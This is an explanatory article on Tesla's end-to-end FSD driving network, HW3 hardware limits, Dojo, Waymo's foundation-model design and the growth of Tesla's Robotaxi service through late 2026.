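The growing collection of networks also used up the computer's capacity. By 2022 the software had more than 1,000 network outputs and over a billion parameters, or adjustable connection strengths. In 2019 Musk presented the second of HW3's two chips as a backup, which a driverless car needs. But in 2021 Milan Kovac, who led the work of fitting the networks into the car, said that one chip controlled the car while the other supplied extra computing power. If the software needed both chips, one probably could not have run all of it if the other failed.

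Tesla began moving away from the design well before it finished the rollout. Its August 2021 plan included a learned planner that could use the vision network's internal features as well as the network's finished description of the scene. In June 2023, when about 400,000 cars had FSD Beta, Elluswamy said that a network could also do all the motion planning, as "one more task instead of it being a separate thing".

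## One network from camera to steering, 2023–2026

On 25 August 2023 Musk broadcast a drive around Palo Alto in a car running version 12 of FSD, in which a neural network had taken over the planning as well. He said no line of code told the car to slow down for speed bumps or leave room for cyclists, and that it had learned to do so from video. He had to take over once in about 45 minutes, when the car was waiting at a red light to go straight on and set off after the green arrow for the left-turn lane came on. Musk said Tesla would fix this by showing the network more video of such lights.

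Tesla began sending version 12 to customers in early 2024. According to its release notes, a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. The cars kept using the older software on highways until late that year. In spring 2024 Tesla renamed the product from FSD Beta to FSD (Supervised).

In the earlier design, Tesla trained one network to find lanes and another to find obstacles, then passed their results to a planner. With an end-to-end network, engineers compare the steering and acceleration it produces with what a good driver did, then adjust the connections all the way back to the layers that process the camera images. If the nose of an oncoming van dips as it brakes, the network can learn to use that clue even though no engineer created a category for it. But it will do so only if the clue helps it match the drivers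 in its training data.

Elluswamy explained Tesla's reasons for using one network at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2025. One of his examples was a large puddle on a narrow road. A driver can go through it or briefly use the oncoming lane, and the right choice depends on how deep the water looks, how far ahead the road is clear and how much the passengers would mind. Engineers would struggle to put those judgements into rules. Another example contrasted chickens about to cross the road with geese standing around. A perception module that outputs only "birds" and their positions leaves out whether they are about to cross, which the planner needs.

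He also explained why the network is hard to train. Thirty seconds of video from several cameras, together with sound, the car's own movements and the route ahead, come to about two billion tokens, or small units of data. The network has to reduce them to two numbers, the next steering command and the next acceleration. So much input contains many accidental patterns that would fit the training examples but fail on the road. Elluswamy's solution was to use data from Tesla's fleet, which could supply the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. Tesla repeated that figure at its shareholder meeting in December 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026).

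### Why copying good drivers is not enough

Imitation learning trains a network to do what a human did in the same situation. Its main weakness has been known since the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained a small network to steer a van. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of them contain few examples of returning to it. Pomerleau had to shift the recorded images sideways to create such examples.

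Suppose a network steers the car 30 centimetres too close to the kerb. The view is now slightly different from anything in the training data, so the next command is more likely to be wrong and take the car even further from situations the network was trained on. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, also at Carnegie Mellon, analysed this problem in 2010. If a network makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is on the expert's path, then over a trip of T steps it makes about εT mistakes if it recovers at once, but the number can grow with εT² if it never recovers.

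A car that makes one decision a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong will spend an average of 0.06 seconds of a ten-minute trip doing the wrong thing, if it always recovers immediately. If its first error instead puts it off course for the rest of the trip, about 6% of trips go wrong, typically halfway through, and the average across all trips rises to about 18 seconds. This is the worst case, and cars on real roads have more chance to recover, but it shows why a low error rate on recorded video is a poor predictor of how a car will drive.

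A network can also learn the right action from the wrong cue. At a red light, a car that is stopped at one moment is usually still stopped the next. A network that receives the car's past speed may learn that a stopped car should remain stopped, and then fail to move when the light turns green.

Waymo ran into these problems itself. Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale reported in *ChauffeurNet* (2018) that 30 million examples of human driving were not enough for pure imitation, even with a separate perception system simplifying the input. They had to add artificial disturbances, so that the network practised recovering from them, and penalties for collisions and leaving the road.

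### Better examples, invented roads and rewards

Tesla's first remedy was to select which drivers the network learned from, because it learned bad habits as readily as good ones. In his biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Walter Isaacson described human reviewers grading clips of customers' driving, with instructions from Musk to look for what "a five-star Uber driver" would do. Very few people stop completely at a stop sign, for example, so Tesla had to look for drivers who did.

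Supervised customers also provide examples that ordinary driving doesn't. When an owner takes over from FSD, the recording shows how a human recovers from a position the network got the car into. In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon showed that repeatedly collecting an expert's corrections and training on them can reduce the growth in errors from T² to roughly T. Tesla's large supervised fleet therefore has an advantage beyond its mileage. But because attentive owners take over early, few recordings show more than the first second of a mistake.

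Tesla fills that gap with simulation. Ordinary simulators need artists and programmers to build a street. In 2023 Elluswamy showed a network that generated video for all eight cameras by predicting what they would record next, and that changed its prediction if someone asked for a lane change. By 2025 Tesla was using a more advanced version to test its driving software. It worked like this:

1. The simulator starts with a real clip, perhaps one in which a car cut in and the owner braked.
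2. The driving network receives the images and chooses a steering angle and acceleration.
3. The simulator generates the images the cameras would have recorded if the car had done that.
4. The driving network responds to the new images, and the loop repeats.

Engineers can therefore run a new version of FSD on an old failure and see what happens. They can also change the scene, such as by making the other car cut in more sharply. Elluswamy said tests on recorded clips alone were a poor guide, because a network that closely matched human commands in the recordings did not necessarily drive well.

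The same loop allows reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and receives a score for the results. A collision might subtract many points and harsh braking a few, while progress along the route might add some. The network gradually makes high-scoring actions more likely, so it can learn to escape from situations that no human in the data ever got into. Yiren Lu and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, tested imitation combined with reinforcement learning in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022). Adding simple rewards to imitation cut failures by more than 38% in the most difficult scenarios. Imitation alone already did fine in easy scenarios, which the human examples covered well.

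A learned simulator is trained on much the same recordings as the driving network, so it may be inaccurate in situations those recordings rarely show. If they contain few skids on black ice, the simulated car may grip the road when a real one would slide, and the network may be rewarded for driving too fast. Tesla has published generated videos but no figures on how well failures in the simulator predict failures on the road.

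### From version 13 to version 15

| Version | First customers | Main changes | Computers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Early 2024 | One network for city streets, extended to highways late in 2024 | HW3 and AI4 |
| 13 | December 2024 | Full-resolution AI4 video; car can set off from a parking space, reverse and park | AI4 |
| 14 | October 2025 | Larger network; detours around blocked roads; choice of where to park on arrival | AI4, with a reduced version for HW3 in 2026 |
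| 15 | 21 November 2026 | New vision encoder, trained partly on internet video; live picture of the surroundings | AI4 |

Tesla began selling cars with the AI4 computer, the successor to HW3, in 2023. As late as 2024, autoevolution reported, those cars ran software written for HW3 in an emulation mode, although AI4 was three to eight times as powerful. Version 13 was the first version that Tesla built around AI4. It processed video 36 times a second and halved the delay between an image reaching the camera and the car responding.

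Version 14 brought route-finding into the network. When a road was closed, the car could choose another route based on what its cameras showed, whereas earlier versions had depended on the navigation system to detect the closure. Musk had said in August 2025 that Tesla was training a model with about ten times as many parameters.

Version 15's main change is in the vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into a description the rest of the network can use. Tesla trained the encoder on millions of internet videos as well as its own recordings, and also uses it in the Robotaxis and in Optimus, its humanoid robot. A car company's fleet rarely records a chain lying on a motorway or a small animal under a hedge, so the internet videos may help with objects like these. Tesla says version 15 is better at detecting both, along with potholes and deep standing water. Version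 15 can drive with a bicycle rack on the back of the car, though Nedelea noted that it won't reverse into a parking space with one.

The size of the new network is uncertain. In *盼了好久的FSD V15，真有25倍安全那么神吗？*, the Chinese car column 底盘研究组 (2026) reported growth from about 1 billion to 10 billion parameters but gave no source. The starting figure looks low, since Tesla's separate networks already had over a billion parameters in total in 2022.

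### What "25 times" measures

Tesla announced that version 15 handled safety-critical situations 25 times better than the previous version. In the release notes, Tesla credits the new encoder with a 25-fold improvement in the critical intervention rate, according to Faisal, so the claim is about how often a human has to step in for safety and does not directly concern crashes.

Electrek's estimate of about 50,000 miles between critical interventions implies that version 14 averaged about 2,000 miles. At that rate, someone who drove 12,000 miles a year would have needed to step in about once every two months.

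Tesla has not explained how it calculated the figure. When it published it, version 15 was only just reaching its first ordinary customers, so the evidence must have come from elsewhere, such as employees' cars, Robotaxis or simulation, each of which would measure something different. If Tesla replayed recordings of moments when owners took over from version 14, version 15 might handle 24 of every 25 and still make new mistakes elsewhere. Engineers would also have been training it to fix those cases.

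An outside tester could not easily check the claim either, because one person would take years to drive 50,000 miles. But Tesla's customers together drive that far in minutes, so the company can compare the two versions on the same roads within weeks of a wide release. It would need to publish the number of miles, the number of interventions and its rule for classifying an intervention as critical.

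### Too little memory bandwidth in older cars

Version 15 does not run on HW3, the computer in about four million Teslas. The main obstacle is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. HW3 has only 32 megabytes of fast memory beside each accelerator, while a network with a billion parameters takes up about 1,000 megabytes at one byte each. Most of the network has to stay in slower memory, and the chip has to fetch that part again for every new set of images.

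At 36 sets of images a second, a rough upper limit on the size of the network follows from the bandwidth alone:

| Chip | Bandwidth, gigabytes a second | Data it can fetch per set of images | Largest network at one byte per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HW3 as specified | 68 | 1.9 gigabytes | 1.9 billion parameters |
| HW3 in practice | About 28 | 0.8 gigabytes | 0.8 billion parameters |
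| AI4 | 224 | 6.2 gigabytes | 6.2 billion parameters |

The real limits are lower, because the chip also has to move other data. Engineers can partly get around them by storing parameters less precisely, running parts of the network less often, or using only some of it for each image. They would probably need a method like these to run a 10-billion-parameter network on AI4, since fetching all of it 36 times a second would take 360 gigabytes a second.

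The gap between HW3's specification and its performance became public on 3 December 2026, when an owner asked about it at Tesla's shareholder meeting. Musk answered that HW3 had about an eighth of AI4's effective bandwidth, although Tesla had planned for a third. He blamed a flaw in the chip's network controller, which moves data around inside the chip, and said another company had designed that part. He did not name the company or say when Tesla found the fault, according to IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026). Electrek calculated the figure of 28 gigabytes a second by taking an eighth of AI4's 224.

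Tesla knew about the shortfall by April, though perhaps not its cause. Musk told investors that month that HW3 could not support driverless operation because it had "only 1/8th the memory bandwidth of Hardware 4", as Teslarati quoted him. The published specifications imply a ratio of about 1 to 3.3.

HW3 was probably too small even without the fault, which reduced its capacity further. A perfect HW3 would still have had less than a third of AI4's bandwidth, and private cars with AI4 still need a driver to supervise them. When Musk told customers in 2019 that HW3 was enough, he did not know how large a network the job would take.

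### What Tesla has offered their owners

HW3 owners in the United States who bought Full Self-Driving paid up to $15,000. In January 2025 Musk said that Tesla would have to replace the computers in their cars, and that he was glad not many people had bought the package. By one estimate, about 300,000 HW3 owners had bought it, or 7 or 8% of the total. In 2026 Tesla gave HW3 cars a reduced version of its software, called v14 Lite.

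The offer of a new computer has since become less clear. In April 2026 Tesla mentioned both discounted trade-ins and retrofits. In October, shareholders voted a question about free upgrades into fifth place for the quarterly earnings call, but Tesla skipped it and answered lower-ranked ones. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, added that nobody mentioned HW3 during the call. At the December meeting Musk said that HW3 owners could transfer the package to a new Tesla and get a discount on the car. He gave no amount or date and announced no retrofit. Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners*, pointed out that Tesla's website still listed the transfer programme as having ended on 31 March.

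The current offer helps only people who want to buy another Tesla. About 9,500 owners from 42 countries have joined a Dutch-based group preparing legal action to recover the price of the software and their cars' lost value. WinFuture's *Tesla* noted that a hardware defect may count for more in court than a mistaken estimate of the computing power needed.

Buyers of new cars now face a milder version of the same uncertainty. In October Elluswamy said that driverless operation would reach customers' cars with version 15 "somewhere around Q2 next year". Tesla plans to start producing AI5, with about ten times AI4's computing power, in the second quarter of 2027. WinFuture reported that AI5 may use enough electricity to reduce a car's range. Musk maintains that AI4 is enough, and the Robotaxis that carry passengers without a monitor are evidence for that, at least inside their geofences.

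### Dojo

Training these networks takes far more computing than running them, and for some years Tesla wanted to build its own computer for the job. It presented the design, called Dojo, in August 2021. Training on video moves huge amounts of data between chips, and the connections are often slower than the chips, so Tesla packed 25 of its D1 chips closely together on one tile, with fast links to neighbouring tiles. A full system would have 120 tiles, or 3,000 chips.

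Tesla said it started producing Dojo in July 2023. Musk expected to spend more than $1 billion on it by the end of 2024, though he called it a long shot. Meanwhile, Tesla bought tens of thousands of Nvidia chips and used them for most of the training of the software versions customers received.

Musk shut Dojo down in August 2025. About 20 of its engineers had left to found a start-up, and Bannon, who led it, was leaving too. Musk called the second generation of Dojo "an evolutionary dead end", because Tesla was also designing AI6, a chip meant for both cars and data centres, and he did not want to split its engineers between two designs. In January 2026 he said that AI5's design was far enough along for Tesla to restart work on a third generation of Dojo. But he said it would be for computing in space, so it may have little to do with training cars.

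Dojo's failure does not seem to have held FSD back much, since Tesla could buy the computing power it needed. According to 凤凰网科技, the company expects to have 400 megawatts of training capacity for its cars and robots combined by the end of 2026.

### Waymo's design

Waymo has also replaced most of its specialised networks with a few large ones. In the early years it used separate models for tasks such as detecting pedestrians or a light turning green, but eventually found them unmanageable. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes their replacement as a foundation model, one large network that the company adapts for several purposes.

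The model has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data and finds the objects around the car. The slow part is a vision-language model, which connects images with concepts expressed in words. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, then trained it further on driving. It is too slow to steer the car and weak at judging exactly where things are, but it can interpret scenes that rarely appear in driving data.

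Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire. If the lane beside it is empty, the fast part correctly finds enough room to pass, but the slow part signals that driving past a fire is a bad idea. Another network, the decoder, takes in both outputs, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path, here perhaps a different route or a U-turn.

A separate validation layer then checks the path for likely collisions and for violations of physical limits and traffic law. It blocks any path that fails.

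The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller network to reproduce its outputs, which usually works better than training the small network from scratch. Waymo also adapts the same foundation model into a simulator and a critic, which searches recorded and simulated drives for poor driving. When the critic flags a real drive in which a car hesitated badly at a junction, for instance, Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the driving model on them and tests the result in the simulator.

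Waymo's method is closer to Tesla's than the companies make it sound. Waymo also trains its model end to end, passing corrections back from the chosen path to the sensor data, and both companies use learned simulators and reinforcement learning. The difference is that Waymo's network always produces a list of objects, lanes and their properties along the way, and other software uses this list to check the path.

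### Does the network need a separate check?

In August 2026 Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried purely end-to-end driving and found it was not safe enough for a fleet of its size. He said that even the best models with trillions of parameters hallucinate, and that a car cannot retry after a mistake. Waymo added that engineers find it hard to understand how a network reached a decision when it goes straight from pixels to steering commands.

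Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so an error that occurs once in a million miles would happen every week. Tesla had reported 10 million driverless miles in total by December 2026, so its network's rarest failures might not yet have occurred.

Waymo has published some evidence that it tested pure end-to-end driving fairly. In 2024 its researchers built EMMA, a model based on Gemini that planned paths directly from camera images. It did well on standard tests, but it could take in only a few frames at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computation. Those were limits of one experimental model, and Waymo has not published the comparison behind Thirumalai's statement or a figure for how far pure end-to-end systems fell short.

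Elluswamy had given Tesla's side of the argument ten months earlier. He said the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning were ill-defined, so any fixed list of objects would leave out something important, such as the difference between the chickens and the geese. He also said an end-to-end network need not be a black box. Tesla's can also produce a map of occupied space, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the street or an explanation in words, which engineers can inspect when something goes wrong. In version 15 customers can see a similar output, because the driving model itself generates the on-screen picture of the surroundings.

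These outputs are useful for finding faults, but they prove little about how the network reached a decision. A network may draw a pedestrian correctly on the screen and still give her too little weight when it steers. An explanation in words may be plausible but have had no influence on the driving. An output also cannot stop the car unless something acts on it. Elluswamy described no equivalent of Waymo's validation layer, though Tesla's taxis may have safeguards he did not mention.

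A safety check adds less if it fails at the same moments as the network. Suppose a network proposes a dangerous path once every 100,000 miles. A layer that catches 95% of them reduces that to once every 2 million miles. But if half of the dangerous paths arise because the system never detected the other vehicle, and the layer relies on the same detections, it can catch 95% of only the other half. One dangerous path then gets through every 190,000 miles. Waymo calls its layer independent, but it also says that the decoder supplies some of the signals for validation, so the two may share some blind spots. A layer that is too sensitive also causes trouble, which is why Uber had delayed its test car's emergency braking.

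Waymo could do much to settle the matter with data it must already have. Each time the layer blocks a path, engineers can simulate what would have happened if the car had followed it. If Waymo published how many blocked paths would have led to a collision, how many were harmless and how many dangerous paths the layer missed, outsiders could see what the layer contributes. Tesla could run a similar test by adding a checking layer to its own cars in shadow mode.

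Crash rates matter, but they will help less on this point. If Waymo's cars crash less, the reason might be lidar, maps or easier streets. If Tesla's driverless taxis build up a long record without serious crashes, that would refute the view that an end-to-end network cannot be safe enough, even if a checking layer might have made it safer. To be reasonably sure that serious failures happen less than once in 10 million miles, a company needs about 30 million miles without one.

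It also needs those miles to be driven on much the same software. Engineers could retrain one head of the old HydraNet and leave the others alone, but retraining a single end-to-end network can change how the car behaves in any situation, so miles driven with version 14 are only indirect evidence about version 15.

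## Tesla's Robotaxi service, 2025–2026

Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Ys, for invited riders only. The driver's seat was empty, and an employee rode in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. The monitor could stop the car but had no pedals and couldn't steer normally. ArenaEV noted that the service counted as a higher level of automation than FSD in private cars, and Tesla had to report crashes under additional federal rules.

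Most of the invited riders promoted Tesla's products, its shares or Musk, according to CNBC. Many posted videos of trouble-free rides. Other videos from the first days showed cars entering the wrong lane, speeding, braking suddenly and letting passengers out in the middle of junctions. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that it was "awfully early" to have so many videos of erratic driving, while Alain Kornhauser of Princeton University thought the car had "handled the situations very well". The riders had little reason to look for faults, which makes the faults they recorded more significant. But nobody counted the uneventful rides, so the videos can't be used to calculate an error rate.

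Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 the rider Joe Tegtmeyer described a 42-minute trip as almost perfect, except that the monitor had to step in at a railway crossing. An engineer deciding whether to remove the monitor would have to count that trip as a failure, even though a passenger might well give it four stars out of five.

Tesla started carrying passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area on 30 July 2025, with an employee in the driver's seat. TeslaMagz's *Tesla Q3, 2025 earnings call* reported that by October the service had driven more than 250,000 miles in Austin and over a million in the Bay Area. The Austin cars had nobody in the driver's seat but still carried a human monitor, although the article described them as operating "without drivers".

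### Taking the monitor out

On 22 January 2026 Tesla began running some of its Austin robotaxis with no employee inside. Other Teslas reportedly followed some of them. People in a following car can quickly reach a stalled taxi or a worried passenger, but unless they can stop the taxi remotely, they can't brake for it if the software makes a mistake.

Tesla expanded slowly at first. It opened in Dallas and Houston on 18 April with no monitor in the cars, but the three cities together produced few driverless miles. The total reached nearly 2 million by the end of September, eight times the figure three months earlier, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026). That implies a total of between 220,000 and 250,000 miles at the end of June, or about 1,500 a day since January, which fifteen cars could have covered by driving 100 miles a day each.

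Musk told investors in 2026 that Tesla was expanding as fast as it could without harming anyone. He said a single injury would make headlines worldwide and prompt regulators to act against the company.

Miami followed on 3 July, then Orlando and Tampa on 21 July. On 3 September Tesla began giving rides in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no driving controls. If problems arise, Tesla cannot put an employee back in the driver's seat, as it can with a Model Y.

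Tesla had 45 Cybercabs registered in Texas when the rides began, in a fleet of about 420 cars. By 21 October it had 449, along with 362 Model Ys. Driverless Model Ys reached Fort Worth on 2 November and San Antonio on 9 November, bringing the service to eight markets. Kothari reported that Cybercab rides began in Dallas on 19 November and that Tesla planned to start them in Miami on 10 December.

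### From 380,000 miles to 10 million

These are some of the driverless totals that Tesla gave between July and December 2026:

| Total as of | Driverless miles | Where Tesla gave the figure | Average per day since the previous figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 July | 380,000 | Second-quarter earnings call | – |
| 3 September | Over 1 million | Cybercab event in Austin | 14,000 |
| 30 September | Nearly 2 million | Third-quarter results | 37,000 |
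| 18 October | 3.1 million | First Robotaxi safety report | 61,000 |
| 2 December | Over 10 million | Post on X | 153,000 |

*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) attributes the July figure to Elluswamy. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports the September announcement.

In October, Tesla published its results and its safety report within about a day of each other, with totals about 1.1 million miles apart because they cover different dates. The results stop at the end of September, while the safety report runs to 18 October. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, put Tesla's best week up to that point at 558,000 driverless miles. Two and a half weeks at a little under that rate would account for the difference. A third October figure, of over 3.3 million miles, fits if it includes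 about three more days.

The 3.1 million miles in Tesla's safety report must be driverless miles only. Tesla's paying customers had already travelled about 2.1 million miles with an employee on board by July, and including them would have brought the total above 5 million. However, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an automatically generated summary, lists California among the places the report covers, and every Robotaxi there has a driver.

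The December figure is harder to interpret because Tesla's post used the word "autonomous" without defining it. 每日经济新闻 reported in *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务累计里程已超1000万英里* (2026) that Tesla had said the miles were driverless. In mid-October the fleet was driving about 80,000 driverless miles a day, and by early December it was driving about 230,000 miles a day, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). If the rate rose steadily between those dates, the fleet added about 7 million miles in 45 days and reached 10.1 million. Including the supervised miles in California would have put the total well above that. This is strong evidence that Tesla was counting driverless miles, though it assumes that the 230,000 miles a day were also driverless.

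The daily rate therefore nearly tripled in about six and a half weeks, growing roughly 18% a week. Most of the growth came from adding cars. Texas had 811 Robotaxis registered for driverless use on 21 October and 1,958 on 4 December, 2.4 times as many. Miles per registered car rose by only about a fifth, from 98 a day to 118, and longer operating hours could account for that. These figures are rough because Texas does not register the Florida cars and some registered cars were not yet carrying passengers. Kothari cited an estimate of just over 1,300 cars in the whole fleet from Robotaxi Tracker, a site that combines public records with user reports.

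The mileage was also concentrated in one city. In the week to 18 October, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin, up 30% from the week before. If that was also Tesla's best week nationally, Austin accounted for 78% of the total. Musk celebrated because the Austin figure was slightly higher than Waymo's weekly average there the previous spring, although Waymo drove about seven times as far as Tesla nationally. Tesla has learned much of what it knows about driverless operation on Austin's roads. The mileage totals don't measure how often remote staff helped the cars.

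### What riders could do with it

Reuters found in July 2026 that several of the newer geofences covered neighbourhoods away from the city centres. The Miami service covered mostly West Miami and a strip towards the suburbs of Doral and Sweetwater, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*. He wrote that even in October the cars kept to low-speed routes, mostly stayed off highways and avoided the harder parts of each city.

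By early December the markets differed greatly in size:

| Market | Cars without a monitor since | Service area, square miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Austin | January 2026 | 689 |
| Dallas | April 2026 | 150 |
| Houston | April 2026 | 254 |
| Miami | July 2026 | 59 |
| Orlando | July 2026 | 26 |
| Tampa | July 2026 | 24 |
| Fort Worth | November 2026 | 144 |
| San Antonio | November 2026 | 274 |

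Tampa's service area is equal to a square about five miles on a side, compared with 26 miles for Austin's. A small area limits riders more than its size suggests, because a trip has to both start and end inside it. If a service area contained half of the places people in a city travel between, and trips were spread evenly among them, it could serve only a quarter of the trips. Real trips are often short and local, which raises that share, but a Tampa resident still can't use the service to commute to an office outside the area.

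Riders also complained about the service. A reviewer for The Verge who tried the Cybercab in September found the ride "welcomely smooth" but criticised long waits, awkward drop-off points and hesitant driving. CNBC reported complaints about waits, drop-offs in the wrong place and trouble with the doors during the Cybercab's first month. Few of these problems are dangerous, but they matter to a taxi business because a car can drive well and still leave a passenger on the wrong side of a six-lane road.

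The service ran from 6 a.m. to midnight in October, and on 12 November Tesla extended it to 24 hours a day in all eight markets. Austin's service area also grew, from about 272 square miles earlier in the year to 443 in November, when it reached Manor in the east and Lakeway in the west. At the start of December Tesla added another 247 square miles, almost all to the north, including Round Rock and the edge of Georgetown. IT之家 reported that enthusiasts had found parts of the enlarged area where they could not book a car, so the map may overstate where the service is available.

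It is less clear whether waits got shorter. Tesla more than doubled its registered cars in Texas between late October and early December, but it also spread them over a much larger area. If the service areas in Dallas and Houston stayed the same size, the number of registered cars per square mile of service area in Texas rose only from about 1.2 to 1.3. On those figures, a typical rider was not much closer to a free car than before, though Tesla may have concentrated cars where demand was highest.

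### Why California still has drivers

The Bay Area service covers 1,096 square miles, more than any of Tesla's driverless markets. An employee in the driver's seat can deal with whatever the software can't, so Tesla has less reason to avoid difficult streets there.

California regulates driverless taxis through two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the technology to the public. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers in the cars and charge them. Tesla avoids most of these requirements because its employees act as drivers and supervise the system, which therefore counts as Level 2. To remove those employees and charge for rides, Tesla would need the DMV's permits for driverless testing and deployment, and the Commission's authorisation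 for a driverless passenger service.

Lambert's explanation is that Tesla does not want to give the DMV the data it would have to report if it went beyond Level 2, but Tesla may have other reasons. Texas and Florida place fewer restrictions on driverless cars, so it would make sense for a company with a limited number of them to start there, regardless of its views on disclosure. Waymo took more than two years to get from its first driverless rides in San Francisco to a service open to everyone.

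Tesla now publishes its driverless mileage every week in its safety report. But it has never published a full count of FSD disengagements, which California asks companies testing under its permits to report. A count from the Bay Area would be useful to outsiders because trained employees have supervised well over a million miles there on a known set of roads.

### Owners' cars in the fleet

In October, Elluswamy told shareholders, in response to one of their most popular questions, that driverless operation would reach customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027. His answer was narrower than many owners had hoped. According to Lambert, Tesla will first let owners add their cars to the Robotaxi fleet, which Tesla will manage. At that stage, an owner's car would drive without supervision only where Robotaxi already operates.

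An owner in Round Rock could send a Model Y to carry passengers in Austin for the afternoon. A Denver owner with the same car and software would still have to watch the road, because Robotaxi doesn't operate there. The Round Rock owner would also have to supervise the car between Austin and San Antonio unless Tesla joined the two service areas.

The first customer-owned cars to join the service will be Model Ys running version 15, according to *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (Mehrotra, 2026). That rules out cars with HW3. Mehrotra noted that Tesla had given no details of earnings or insurance.

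Earnings and insurance are both central to whether the plan makes sense for an owner. In 2019 Tesla estimated that a car could make a gross profit of $30,000 a year. At December's average of 118 miles a day, a car covers about 43,000 miles a year, so it would have to make a gross profit of about 70 cents on every mile, including those it drives empty. A privately owned car would probably cover fewer miles, because its owner is likely to want it during the morning and evening rush, when passengers do too. If the car hits a cyclist while driving empty, the owner will not have driven it, chosen the trip or written the software, so owners will want a contract that makes Tesla bear the cost.

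Using privately owned cars as robotaxis also poses practical problems. Hogan pointed out in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon* that somebody has to charge, clean and maintain a taxi and match it with riders, which is easier with a dedicated fleet. Tesla could do this work for owners at its own depots, but it would presumably take a larger share of the fares.

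### Buying a Cybercab

*Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales* (Dow, 2026) reported that Tesla began looking for companies to buy fleets of Cybercabs on the day the rides started. The search did not include private owners who had waited years to earn money from their cars.

In October Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice-president of engineering, said the company was trying to get Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026. At the time, every Cybercab it built was going into its own fleet. He said Tesla would "start small this year" and learn about delivery, ownership and fleet management, according to Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*. Potter, in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*, called it a pilot run.

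Musk lowered expectations further on the same call, saying that Tesla would own the "vast majority" of Cybercabs and sell rides in them, and that the Model 3 and Model Y were the cars people would want to own. He had earlier promised that customers could buy a Cybercab for less than $30,000, and what owners could earn from it was a large part of his pitch when he presented the car.

Even a customer who gets one of the first Cybercabs may not be able to do much with it. The car has no steering wheel, so its owner can't take over, as a Model Y owner can, when FSD makes a mistake or the route leaves the driverless area. This rules out using FSD (Supervised), and the car can go only where Tesla is willing to let it drive alone. In early December that meant parts of eight metropolitan areas at most, and Tesla's own Cybercabs were carrying passengers in only two of them. NHTSA was also still examining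 whether a car without the usual controls met federal safety standards.

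## Tesla and its rivals compared at the end of 2026

By December 2026 Tesla was the second-largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, well behind Waymo. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said in October that Waymo was operating in 15 major American cities. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox, which was much smaller, began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August. Its box-shaped vehicle has facing seats and no driving controls. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go and Pony.ai had both grown a great deal since 2024.

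These companies publish different figures at different times, so each count below is dated. Most of the figures for Zoox and the Chinese services are about a year old and are probably too low now.

| | Tesla | Waymo | Zoox | Apollo Go | Pony.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless miles | Over 10 million (2 December 2026) | Over 270 million (June 2026) | – | About 87 million (October 2025) | – |
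| Rides a week | – | Over 500,000, all paid (October 2026) | – | 250,000 in its best week (October 2025) | – |
| Cities | 8 (December 2026) | 15 (October 2026) | 2 (November 2025) | 22, at various stages (October 2025) | 4 (November 2025) |
| Fleet | About 1,300, by an outside count (December 2026) | Over 3,000 (December 2025) | About 50 (November 2025) | Over 1,000 (2025) | 961 (November 2025) |
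| Sensors | Cameras | Cameras, lidar, radar | Cameras, lidar, radar, thermal cameras | Cameras, lidar, radar | Cameras, lidar, radar |
| Highways and airports | Mostly off highways (October 2026) | Both, in some cities | City streets (2025) | Both, in some cities | Both, in some cities |

The number of cities is a poor measure of a service's size because service areas vary so much. In October Waymo's Las Vegas area covered 24 square miles, the same as Tesla's in Tampa, while Tesla's Austin area is now about 29 times that size. Waymo was still admitting riders gradually in Las Vegas, according to Waymo (2026).

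Airports cover little area but are important because they generate many long, expensive trips. Waymo began serving San Antonio's airport on 14 October and Las Vegas's a week later. It had begun taking the public on highways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco in November 2025.

Tesla reports miles rather than rides, so comparing rides requires assuming that it drives as many miles per ride as Waymo. If Waymo gave about 500,000 rides a week in the spring, it drove roughly 7.7 miles per ride, including miles driven empty. At that ratio, Tesla's early December mileage would amount to about 210,000 rides a week. The real number may well be lower, because Tesla had just enlarged its service area and added hundreds of cars, some of which may have spent much of the day waiting or driving empty.

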